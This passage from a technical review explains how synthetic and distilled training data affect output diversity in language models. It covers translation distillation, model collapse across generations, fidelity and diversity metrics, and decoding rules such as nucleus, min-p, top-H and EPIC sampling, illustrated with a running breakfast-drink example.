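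### Models that predict every word at once

Low-entropy targets help even more in *non-autoregressive* translation, where a model predicts all the words of a sentence at once for speed. The simplest version chooses each word without knowing the others. Suppose people translate "merci" as "thank you" half the time and as "many thanks" the other half. The model learns that the first word is "thank" or "many" and the second is "you" or "thanks", each with probability 0.5. When it samples the words independently, half of its outputs are "thank thanks" or "many you". If "merci" is always translated as "thank you" in the training data, these errors disappear.

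In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) paired every English sentence with a German, a Spanish and a French translation, without indicating which language to produce. An ordinary autoregressive model usually wrote its whole translation in one language, while the non-autoregressive model mixed languages within a sentence. After training on the ordinary model's output, the non-autoregressive model mostly kept to one language. Training on one randomly chosen translation of each sentence also helped, but less. The ordinary model probably chose its language more systematically than random selection did, which made the choice easier to learn.

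They then measured two properties of distilled data. *Complexity* is the entropy of a source word's translation, averaged over source words. They measured *faithfulness* by the forward KL divergence of these word translations from those in the human data, so a lower value means more faithful data. A simple non-autoregressive model scored 11.4 BLEU when trained on human English–German translations. When trained on a teacher's output, it scored 19.5 with beam search, 18.9 with greedy search, 14.6 with sampling from the top ten words, and 6.6 with plain sampling.

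Sampled translations were harder to learn than beam-search translations (complexity of 3.62 versus 1.90) and further from the human ones (divergence of 3.35 versus 2.95). The teacher was trained with label smoothing, which may explain part of the gap.

The benefit of simpler, lower-entropy training data shrinks as the student model becomes able to learn more varied data. The simplest student did best with translations from a small teacher, whose output was less complex. A stronger student, which revises its translation over several rounds, did best with the largest teacher. Zhou and colleagues improved a strong student further, from 26.94 to 27.32 BLEU, by training it on whichever of the teacher's top three beam-search outputs was closest to the human translation. In *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that less varied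 vocabulary and simpler word order each helped non-autoregressive models learn which source and target words correspond.

### One translation or ten

These experiments gave the student one target per source sentence. A single sample represents the teacher's distribution poorly, because it may be a bad translation and the student gets no alternative. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether sampling does better with more translations per sentence. The teachers were NLLB-200 models, which cover 200 languages, and the autoregressive students had 65 million parameters, about 5 percent as many as the smaller teacher. The study covered translation between English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara with several decoding methods, but left out plain sampling because the teachers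 had been trained with label smoothing.

With 100,000 source sentences and one translation of each, beam search generally produced better student models than nucleus sampling or sampling from the top ten. With up to ten translations of each, the sampling methods generally produced better students, even though their individual translations were worse. For English to Swahili, the improvement came from the variety of the set rather than from a better chance of including one very good translation. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues trained a student on only the best of the ten samples for each sentence, chosen by an automatic quality score, and it did about as well as a student trained on one random sample per sentence.

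The advantage of sampling faded as the number of source sentences grew: it was still present with 500,000 but no longer consistent with 1 million. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues relate this to vocabulary. Greater variety helped until the training data contained about 87 percent of the words in the Swahili test set, or 95 percent of those in the English one, after which accurate translations mattered more. With enough different source sentences, even beam search covers most of the vocabulary, because the variety comes from the inputs.

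Distillation with a single beam-search translation can also make the student worse at preserving gender, which a general quality score can miss. On a test of whether translations from English keep the gender that the sentence indicates, the teacher scored 52.9 percent for Swahili. A student trained on one beam-search translation per sentence scored 49.2 percent, and one trained on ten nucleus samples scored 51.7 percent. The differences are small, but sampling also did better than single beam-search translations for Igbo and Bambara. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the loss to beam search's tendency to select the most frequent words, which strengthens the teacher's existing bias in the student.

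## What happens to models trained on text written by language models?

In the translation experiments, every synthetic sentence corresponded to a human one. A language model that writes training data from a short request has no corresponding human text to constrain it, and it often writes both the question and the answer. Developers can also use the newly trained model to write the next training set, so losses from each round carry over to the next.

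### One source or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether text from several models is a better substitute for human text than text from one model. They used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 prompts with human-written responses. In one version of the data, a single Llama 3.1 model wrote new responses to the prompts. In another, the responses came from Llama and three models from other developers. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version. The models that wrote the responses were roughly the same size as the model being trained. The table gives the average perplexity on about 1,500 held-out human responses, where lower is better.

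| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| Text from one model | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Text from four models | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human text | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Fine-tuning the smaller model on its own text made it worse at predicting human responses. This is unsurprising, because the text came from nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7, so the model was learning a sharpened version of its own output distribution. It had more to learn from other models' text, which it found harder to predict. Before fine-tuning, its median perplexity was 1.3 on its own responses, 2.6 on those of the other small models and 7.0 on human ones.

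The comparison can't separate the effect of using more sources from the effect of using unfamiliar ones, because all the single-source sets came from the Llama family. A set written entirely by one of the other models might have done as well as the mixture. The mixture also had no measurable effect on the range of meanings in the fine-tuned models' answers, although Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with average embedding distance, which changes little when variety is added. Even the best synthetic set fell well short of human text.

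### Scoring fidelity and diversity separately

A synthetic data set can differ from human text because its individual texts are odd, or because it leaves things out. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, score the two faults separately. They turn both the synthetic set and a reference set into embeddings and proceed as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each synthetic text to the nearest reference text. Call the average N.
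2. Find the cheapest way to move the synthetic texts onto the reference texts so that every reference text receives its full share. The average distance moved is the *Wasserstein distance*, W, which is never smaller than N.
3. Divide by κ, the average distance between two randomly chosen reference texts, and compute

fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

Suppose coffee, tea and juice are all at distance 1 from each other and the human answers are the reference, which makes κ 0.62. A generator that always answers "coffee" has a fidelity of 1, since every answer matches a human one exactly. But half of its answers would have to move to tea or juice to match the human proportions, so W is 0.5 and the diversity is 0.45. At temperature 0.5, the diversity is 0.78. A generator that gives answers in the right proportions but garbles each one, leaving it at distance 0.3 from the proper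 answer, has a diversity of 1 and a fidelity of 0.62.

To test whether diversity matters for training, Wang and colleagues made seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 wrote variations on a subset of the roughly 7,400 training problems, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The narrowest version used 0.1 percent of the problems, or about seven, with 999 variations of each. The broadest used 10 percent, with nine variations of each, so all the versions were about the same size. The reference set contained one variation of every training problem. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, on each version and tested it on the original GSM8K test problems.

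Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the diversity score and −0.67 with fidelity, though the latter was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 wrote the problems at temperature 1.5, well above the usual settings. This didn't make up for having too few seeds, and most of the useful variety came from the prompts.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven data sets vary along one scale, the number of seeds, and anything that rises with that number would correlate with accuracy. It doesn't show that the score could rank data sets made by different methods. Each version also included its own seeds, so the broader ones contained more human-written problems. Wang and colleagues answer this last point well, since the model they trained on the reference set, which contained no original problems, did better than one trained on the original GSM8K.

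### Classifiers that gained nothing from unique texts

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares 11 augmentation methods for classifying text when some classes are rare. The benchmark covers seven data sets, with 5,000 human examples from each and about 5,000 added ones. Four of the methods reuse or lightly alter human text, and the other seven generate text with Llama-3.1-8B. EmbSMOTE, the main baseline, picks a point between the embeddings of two texts from the same class and adds the closest human training text of that class, so it only repeats texts already in the data.

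The choice of method made almost no difference on the three most balanced data sets. It made the most difference on GoEmotions, a set of social media comments labelled with 28 emotions, where the most common label occurred over 500 times as often as the rarest. Performance was measured by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over classes, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. Macro F1 on GoEmotions was 0.182 without augmentation, 0.292 with EmbSMOTE and 0.257 with the best of the generating methods. Across all seven data sets, six published generating methods beat EmbSMOTE in 2 of 42 comparisons, tied in 16 and lost in 24.

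Inoshita then checked which properties of the added text correlated with better classifier performance. The share of unique texts had a correlation of −0.17 with macro F1 within data sets, which was not significant. Vocabulary breadth, measured as the ratio of different words to total words, had a correlation of 0.51, and average length had one of −0.34. These last two results may partly be the same finding, because the vocabulary ratio falls as texts get longer, and the language models often wrote longer texts than people did.

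Inoshita argues that preserving the structure of the classes matters most. A human text that someone labelled "pride" still expresses pride when EmbSMOTE repeats it, whereas a model asked for a proud comment may write a joyful one, which then carries the wrong label. The gap between the two methods was concentrated in classes with 20 to 250 human examples, which is enough data to learn from but not much more. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the design of the methods and on plots of the embeddings, in which the generated texts lie apart from the human ones. None of the five properties in the correlation analysis measures how well the added texts fit their class.

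Longer training could also explain part of the result. Every classifier made three passes over its data, so doubling the data doubled the number of updates. Adding copies of the human texts with randomly inserted punctuation raised the score on the 28-emotion task from 0.182 to 0.284.

### How these results fit together

The studies by Wang and Inoshita use "diversity" for different quantities. A hundred differently worded orders for coffee are all unique, but they cover only one of the three breakfast drinks. A measure of uniqueness scores them above a hundred one-word answers that name the three drinks in the human proportions, because those answers contain only three unique texts. The diversity score of Wang and colleagues ranks the one-word answers higher.

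The studies also differ in what the generated text could add. The GSM8K model saw between about 7 and 740 human problems, so new kinds of problem filled a gap. The classifiers already had 5,000 human examples. When Inoshita reduced that number to 1,000 on a 13-class version of GoEmotions, the most elaborate generation method scored 0.200 and EmbSMOTE scored 0.184. At 5,000, EmbSMOTE led by 0.597 to 0.521. The generation method's lead at 1,000 is smaller than the variation between runs, but the reversal fits the other evidence.

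The accuracy of the targets also matters. In the mathematics experiment, a strong model solved every new problem, while the emotion task relied on a model with 8 billion parameters to write text that expressed the requested emotion. When Inoshita replaced Llama with the newer Qwen3-8B in the most elaborate method, the method's score on the 28 emotions rose from 0.229 to 0.281, most of the way to EmbSMOTE's 0.292. Inoshita attributes the remaining gap to the limits of generating text and checking it afterwards. The size of the improvement suggests that a weak generator was a large part of the problem, though on the 13-class version the newer model still trailed by 0.05.

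These results all fit the rule that extra variety helps when the targets are correct and the variety covers cases that occur in real use but are missing from the training data. The four-model mixture plausibly helped because it supplied kinds of response that Llama rarely wrote. Lago and colleagues cite a related pretraining finding that the best mixture of original and rephrased text depended on a trade-off between variety of wording and variety of meaning.

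### Sharpening over repeated rounds

*Model collapse* is the usual name for the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on their own output or their predecessors'. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identify at least four meanings of the term in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few modes. Two mechanisms can cause this shrinking.

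One is sharpening. Suppose the breakfast generator starts with the human probabilities and produces an unlimited number of answers at temperature 0.9. A new generator learns the resulting proportions exactly, produces its own answers at temperature 0.9, and so on. There is no sampling error and no fault in the training, but each round raises the probabilities to the power 1/0.9 and rescales them:

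| Rounds | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Entropy (bits) | Forward KL from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.46 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 2.5 |

A single round loses about 0.02 bits, which few experiments would detect. Ten rounds at temperature 0.9 have the same effect as sampling once at temperature 0.35, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

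The other mechanism is that finite samples can miss rare events. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, gave this as a main cause. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), their 2024 paper separates an early stage, when rare material disappears, from a late stage, when the output has little variety left. Suppose one person in a thousand drinks cocoa, and each generator learns from 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The chance that cocoa is missing is 37 percent after the first round and 84 percent by the tenth. Over those ten rounds, the shares of coffee, tea and juice hardly change.

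As in the earlier example with ten answers per round, finite sampling eventually leaves only one answer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so the breakfast generator would settle on juice one time in five, whereas sharpening would always lead it to coffee. Larger samples slow the loss of rare answers but don't reduce sharpening. Sampling at temperature 1 stops the sharpening, but rare answers still disappear.

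### Generations of language models

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran such a loop with OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on human-written text, used it to generate a synthetic version of the training set, fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT on that version, and continued for six generations. They did this for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Each cell of the table gives the value for human text, then for the first and sixth generations.

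| Task | Different three-word sequences (%) | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1, 68.5, 49.2 | 3.17, 1.65, 0.82 | 46.6, 47.2, 46.6 |
| Abstracts | 75.0, 48.3, 29.5 | 4.52, 3.80, 4.10 | 40.4, 39.4, 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6, 44.2, 38.6 | 4.84, 4.23, 1.96 | 43.7, 41.4, 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in all three tasks and sentence structure in two, while the variety of meaning changed little. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the opposite after post-training, where wording stayed varied and meaning narrowed. Stable variety of meaning doesn't imply that the content was good, because Guo and colleagues found that texts became steadily less coherent from sentence to sentence. Some later abstracts filled up with invented links to data and code, because real abstracts in that collection often contain such links.

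Guo and colleagues conclude that variety falls fastest in the most open-ended task. Their results for sentence structure support this, but those for three-word sequences don't, since after the first generation that variety fell least in stories. The decoding settings also differed between tasks. For summaries, the model sampled at temperature 0.3 from the top 10 percent of the probability, and for stories at 0.7 from the top 90 percent. All the settings sharpened the distribution, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharpening from the effect of losing rare events.

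In a further test on stories, they made one fifth of each generation's training set fresh human text, which slowed the decline only slightly. When they discarded the fifth of synthetic stories that a classifier judged least grammatical, the decline got worse, presumably because such filters favour ordinary sentences. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026), a later study of the same kind of loop, also reports a loss of deep sentence structure, while some surface features became more frequent.

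Drayson and colleagues varied only the decoding method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a 2025 model with 360 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Generation 0 learned from human text, and each later generation learned from continuations written by the previous one. The table compares generations 0 and 9. The variety score measures how little each text repeats itself, and human text scores 89. MAUVE ranges from 0 to 100.

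| Model and decoding | Variety | MAUVE | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, greedy search | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1 → 1 | 29 → 83 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 94 → 23 | 29 → 45 |
| GPT-2, plain sampling | 95 → 99.8 | 90 → 7 | 29 → 59 |
| SmolLM2, greedy search | 7 → 3 | 4 → 1 | 13 → 90 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 83 → 24 | 91 → 22 | 13 → 24 |
| SmolLM2, plain sampling | 91 → 92 | 91 → 84 | 13 → 15 |

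A temperature of 0.9 did little apparent harm to either model in generation 0, but by generation 9 it had removed about 70 percent of the variety, which is consistent with the breakfast calculation. Greedy search raised perplexity the most.

Plain sampling did the most damage to GPT-2, but it made the model's text less repetitive than human text rather than more, and the text bore little resemblance to human writing. GPT-2's samples are too random from the start, and each generation learned from the odd tokens in the previous generation's text. Plain sampling did almost no harm to SmolLM2. The best temperature for a training loop therefore depends on whether the model starts out too random or too predictable, and model collapse doesn't always involve entropy collapse.

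### Keeping the human data

In most of these experiments, each generation's text replaced the human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the web when new text arrives. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous data, cross-entropy on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier synthetic ones, cross-entropy stayed level or fell. Having more data explains only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

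They also prove a bound for linear regression. Each round fits a linear model, uses it to label the same inputs with fresh random noise, and passes the labels on. If c is the expected error of the first fit, the error after n fits is

replacing the data: c × n

accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 c

When the data accumulate, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the training set that first includes them, so their noise has a weight of 1/i in the model and 1/i² in the squared error. After ten fits, the error is 10c if new data replace the old and 1.55c if the data accumulate. After two fits with replacement, the error is 2c. This agrees with an older statistical result, described in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that an estimate from synthetic data has about twice the variance of one from the real data.

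The proof relies on noise that averages to zero. Sharpening pushes every round in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. The following table repeats the breakfast calculation at temperature 0.9 with three ways of assembling the training data:

| Training data in each round | Entropy after 10 rounds | Entropy after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated answers only | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Original human answers and an equal number from every round so far | 1.43 | 1.35 |
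| Half human answers, half latest generated answers | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Accumulation greatly slows the fall in entropy but doesn't stop it, because the human answers shrink to 9 percent of the data after ten rounds and 1 percent after a hundred. Keeping the share of human answers constant does stop the fall, though the level where entropy settles can be low. With 20 percent human answers and a temperature of 0.7, the settings in Guo and colleagues' story experiment, entropy levels off at 0.74 bits, half the human value. This may be why fresh human text helped so little in that experiment.

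Argmax decoding is the extreme case. If every round adds an equal batch of "coffee" to the human answers, entropy falls to 0.31 bits after ten rounds, and the divergence from the human distribution keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say they didn't test deterministic generation, but at a temperature of 0.3, accumulation still kept the cross-entropy from rising. However, the accumulating models also trained for more steps in each generation, which could hide a small loss.

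Their text experiments also couldn't test whether rare features of human writing survive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data. When they ran the same comparison on an image model trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Accumulation also means that training takes more compute with every generation. Drayson and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and found that including text from earlier generations made no significant difference compared with using only the latest.

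The dispute is therefore partly about which assumptions are realistic. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses predict milder effects in practice than the original experiments suggested. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a progressive loss of information about the real distribution. It lists two main remedies, accumulating old data and regularly adding real data. In the breakfast calculation, only a steady supply of human answers sets a lower limit on entropy.

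### Resampling with a detector

Keeping a steady share of human text requires knowing which texts are human. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the studies that documented collapse offer no procedure for deciding this in a corpus without labels. Drayson and colleagues propose to estimate it with a detector of machine-written text:

1. Fine-tune a small classifier on a public collection of human texts and texts from 27 language models.
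2. Apply it to every text in the mixed corpus to get q, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text.
3. Give the text a weight proportional to (1 − q)^b. The exponent b, which is at least 1, compensates for the detector's tendency to label too many texts as machine-written.
4. Draw a new training set at random according to the weights. It is 1.5 times as large as the corpus, and no text may appear more than ten times.

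In a test over nine generations of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with equal amounts of human and synthetic text in the corpus, models trained on the whole corpus got steadily worse, while models trained on the resampled sets didn't. Resampling lowered the final perplexity on human text by 25.7 percent for GPT-2 with plain sampling and by between 1.5 and 4.5 percent in the other three cases.

Training on the resampled sets gave better results than training on the human half of the corpus alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But each resampled set was three times as large as the human half, counting repeats, so longer training may account for some of the advantage. For SmolLM2 at temperature 0.9, the case closest to entropy collapse, resampling raised the variety of the final model's text by 11 percent but lowered its MAUVE score by 10 percent.

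The detector's accuracy limits how well the method works. The detector was right 95 percent of the time on text from the same sources as its training data, and 86 percent of the time on unfamiliar kinds of text with GPT-4 as the machine author. The human texts it wrongly flags are the ones that read most like machine text. Resampling makes those texts rarer, so the errors don't cancel out.

A general detector may also miss that a generator produces some answers too often. In the breakfast set, generated "coffee" replaced half the human answers. With a perfect detector for this mixture, the weights would restore the human proportions at b = 1, as importance weights do. At b = 2 they would overcorrect and leave coffee at 25 percent. But a detector trained on other generators has learned general signs of machine writing, which don't show that this generator produces "coffee" too often. If it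 rates all the answers as equally human, they get the same weight and coffee stays at 75 percent.

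## Can variety be restored when the text is generated?

A developer who cannot retrain a generator can still make its output more varied by changing how it picks tokens, what prompt it receives, or which model writes the first draft. Bringing the output closer to human text is harder, because measures of variety also rise when a generator adds nonsense or gives rare answers too often.

### Rules for picking the next token

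Suppose people complete "At breakfast I drink" with coffee, tea, juice or cocoa. A model has learned roughly the right proportions, but it also gives 10 percent of the probability to "gravel" and "sofa", and it ranks "gravel" above "cocoa". Each decoding rule turns the model's distribution into a different one:

| Rule | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Gravel | Cocoa | Sofa | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
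| People | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Plain sampling | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.07 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2.33 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.91 |
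| Locally typical, 0.3 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues object to a fixed k because some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two. A small k removes good words when there are many, and a large k keeps bad ones when there are few. *Nucleus* sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their total reaches p. If "coffee", "tea" and "juice" total only 0.85 and p is higher, it also keeps the next token, "gravel". *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the top one.

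*Locally typical* sampling, from *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), prefers tokens that carry about as much information as the model expects:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution, here 2.07 bits.
2. Find how far each token's surprisal is from that entropy. Tea is 0.07 bits away, juice 0.66, coffee 0.92 and the rest about 2 or more.
3. Add tokens in this order until their total probability reaches a threshold.

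At a threshold of 0.3, the rule keeps tea and juice and deletes coffee, the most common human answer. *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model* (2023) points out that this can happen. At 0.9, the rule keeps the same four tokens as nucleus sampling.

In *Top-H Decoding*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) limit entropy directly with a method called top-H. It tries to stay as close as possible to the model's distribution while using at most a fraction α of its entropy. They prove that this amounts to keeping as much probability as the limit allows. Finding the best set of tokens is NP-hard, so top-H approximates it by adding tokens in order of probability and stopping before the one that would exceed the limit. With their usual α of 0.4, the limit in the example is 0.83 bits. Coffee and tea together have an entropy of 0.94 bits, so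 only coffee remains. An α of 0.5 would also keep tea, and 0.7 would add juice.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues designed top-H for high temperatures, where it does well. They had GPT-4o compare an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to a set of open-ended instructions. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the win rate fell by 34 percent with nucleus sampling and by 4 percent with top-H. But GPT-4o judged answers one at a time, so the test can't show a loss of variety. With an α of 0.4, top-H removes at least 60 percent of the entropy at every step, which is far too much for data meant to follow the human distribution, unless the model starts out much too random.

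### What the cut-offs remove

Temperature sampling gives every token some probability, but top-k and nucleus sampling set some probabilities to exactly zero. In the example, no text the developer generates with top-k or nucleus sampling will mention cocoa, however many they generate. Because human texts sometimes do, the forward KL divergence from human text is infinite.

Such losses add up over a text. If nucleus sampling removed 5 percent of the probability at each step, 64 percent of the 20-token samples drawn from the model without a cut-off would contain at least one excluded token. Many of those samples are texts nobody would write, which explains why cut-offs can improve the match on average. In the GPT-2 experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 produced text with a perplexity of 13.1 and a Self-BLEU of 0.32, close to the human values of 12.4 and 0.31. Top-k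 sampling with k = 40 produced text that was too predictable, with a perplexity of 6.9 and a Self-BLEU of 0.39, and it needed a k of several hundred to come close to the human values.

HUSE uses the probability a generator gives to each text, so it can detect missing outputs. Nucleus and top-k sampling at first scored almost zero on it, even though people liked their text. Holtzman and colleagues then mixed 10 percent of the model's original distribution back in, and nucleus sampling scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling. A developer generating training data could use the same mixture to keep rare words possible, though it would introduce some errors.

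Which words a sampling rule removes also depends on how predictable the next word is. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) compared several rules on the largest GPT-2 model. Nucleus sampling cut heavily where the next word was fairly predictable, as after "Barack Obama went to the White". A fixed minimum probability cut heavily where many words were possible, as after "My name is". Locally typical sampling behaved like nucleus sampling in the first case and kept more entropy in the second.

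### Rare answers mixed with errors

No cut-off in the example can keep cocoa and exclude gravel, because gravel ranks higher. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a failure of *order calibration* and find it in many current models. They took the possible next tokens at a point in a text, completed the text greedily after each one, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were interleaved far down the ranking. Even the best possible cut-off excluded some valid continuations or admitted invalid ones, and the problem got worse over the next two tokens. Larger models did only slightly better.

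To measure how much variety this loses, they let an oracle restrict the first two steps to tokens judged valid, then sampled normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k and 0.25 for nucleus sampling at the best settings that kept at least 80 percent of outputs valid. The scores varied a lot, but the oracle's higher average fits the explanation.

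The other fault is in the shape of the distribution. The model gives too much probability to a few valid tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail that contains many errors. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lifts cocoa from 5 to 8 percent, but also lifts the nonsense from 10 to 16 percent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one. They assume that probability falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next, and they measure diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number that exist. If temperature is the only control used to keep nearly all outputs valid, diversity is at most about 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of steps that offer a choice, which is about a thousandth for ten such steps.

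The model's ranking of tokens is not always at fault. When asked for a random US state, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct achieved perfect validity and diversity with a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step, but not for strings of random digits. The measure used treats all valid answers as equally desirable, which suits random digits but not human data. A perfect score on the breakfast question would require cocoa to be as common as coffee.

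Raising the temperature does not restore human proportions, even when there are no errors to avoid. In the earlier breakfast example, people chose coffee 50 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and juice 20 percent. Training on the reward with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 changed these shares to 73, 16 and 11 percent. A temperature of 2.46 brings coffee back to 50 percent, but leaves tea at 27 and juice at 23. If training had made juice more common than tea, no temperature could put tea back ahead. A temperature that suits one prompt can also be far too high for another where training changed the proportions less.

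### Weighing each token by what follows it

All these rules look only at the probabilities for the next token. Two tokens can be equally probable and still lead to very different texts, one to a repetitive loop and the other to a wide choice of continuations. Since applying temperature to whole texts is impractical, *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* uses an estimate of the entropy of the next few tokens instead. Its method, EPIC, gives each candidate token y the probability

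q_α(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−α H(y))

where q(y) is the model's probability and H(y) is the entropy, in nats, of the next k tokens if the model chooses y. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the continuations have entropies of 1 and 6 nats. With α = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. With α = −0.2 they are the other way round, so the same formula can make a model less random or more so.

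The best α is the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best α can't raise cross-entropy on that text. The paper also proves that at this α, the average lookahead entropy of the model's choices equals that of the human choices. However, the proof averages over beginnings written by people. In use, the model continues its own text, so evidence of calibration there has to come from experiments. In such a test, EPIC tracked the target entropy closely while looking only four tokens ahead, but top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling consistently missed it.

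Computing H(y) for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. EPIC therefore uses a known sampling method, which adds a random number from a particular distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Because the possible range of H(y) is limited, most tokens can't have the highest total whatever their lookahead entropy is, so EPIC doesn't compute it for them. At the largest α in the experiments, the method is expected to need about four entropy estimates per generated token. Each estimate requires running the model ahead, so EPIC takes more computation than a simple cut-off.

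On story prompts, a language model acting as judge preferred EPIC to tuned min-p 58 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for top-k and 51 percent for nucleus sampling against the same baseline. EPIC's stories also had the lowest Self-BLEU of any method that produced readable text, about equal to that of human stories. On a sample of school mathematics problems, EPIC answered 85.4 percent correctly and greedy search 79.3 percent. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/82, so the sample may have contained only 82 problems, which would make EPIC's lead five correct answers.

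EPIC reweights tokens without deleting them, which is an advantage for matching human data. But it aligns only the average entropy, and texts with the right average can still have the wrong content. Where human text is scarce, α may also come from a larger model's text, and the target is then that model's entropy.

### Sampling rules in models trained on preferences

In models trained on human preferences, the choice of sampling rule may also affect how much reward the text earns. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

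1. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z.
2. In a large sample from π*, the average of ln π*(y) is close to minus the entropy of π*, by the same reasoning as for coin tosses.
3. The average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β is therefore nearly constant. If one is higher, the other must be lower.

They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using five sampling rules at five temperatures and generating 2,000 texts for each combination. They then resampled each set, accepting or rejecting texts to correct for the sampling rule. Across the resampled sets, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93, but across individual texts the correlation was 0.38. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with a higher reward, and cut-offs did the opposite.

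The correction matters because an ordinary change of temperature also changes the entropy, and therefore the constant in step 3. In the breakfast example, a temperature of 2.46 brings coffee back from 73 to 50 percent, but it also lowers the average reward from 0.973 to 0.950 and reduces the average reference probability. The theorem also allows little change in either average, because both settle at fixed values in a large enough sample from one policy. The resampled sets probably remained different because each was drawn only from its own 2,000 texts. The result is useful for understanding reward, but it gives no reason to expect a sampling rule to restore the original proportions.

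### Asking for several answers

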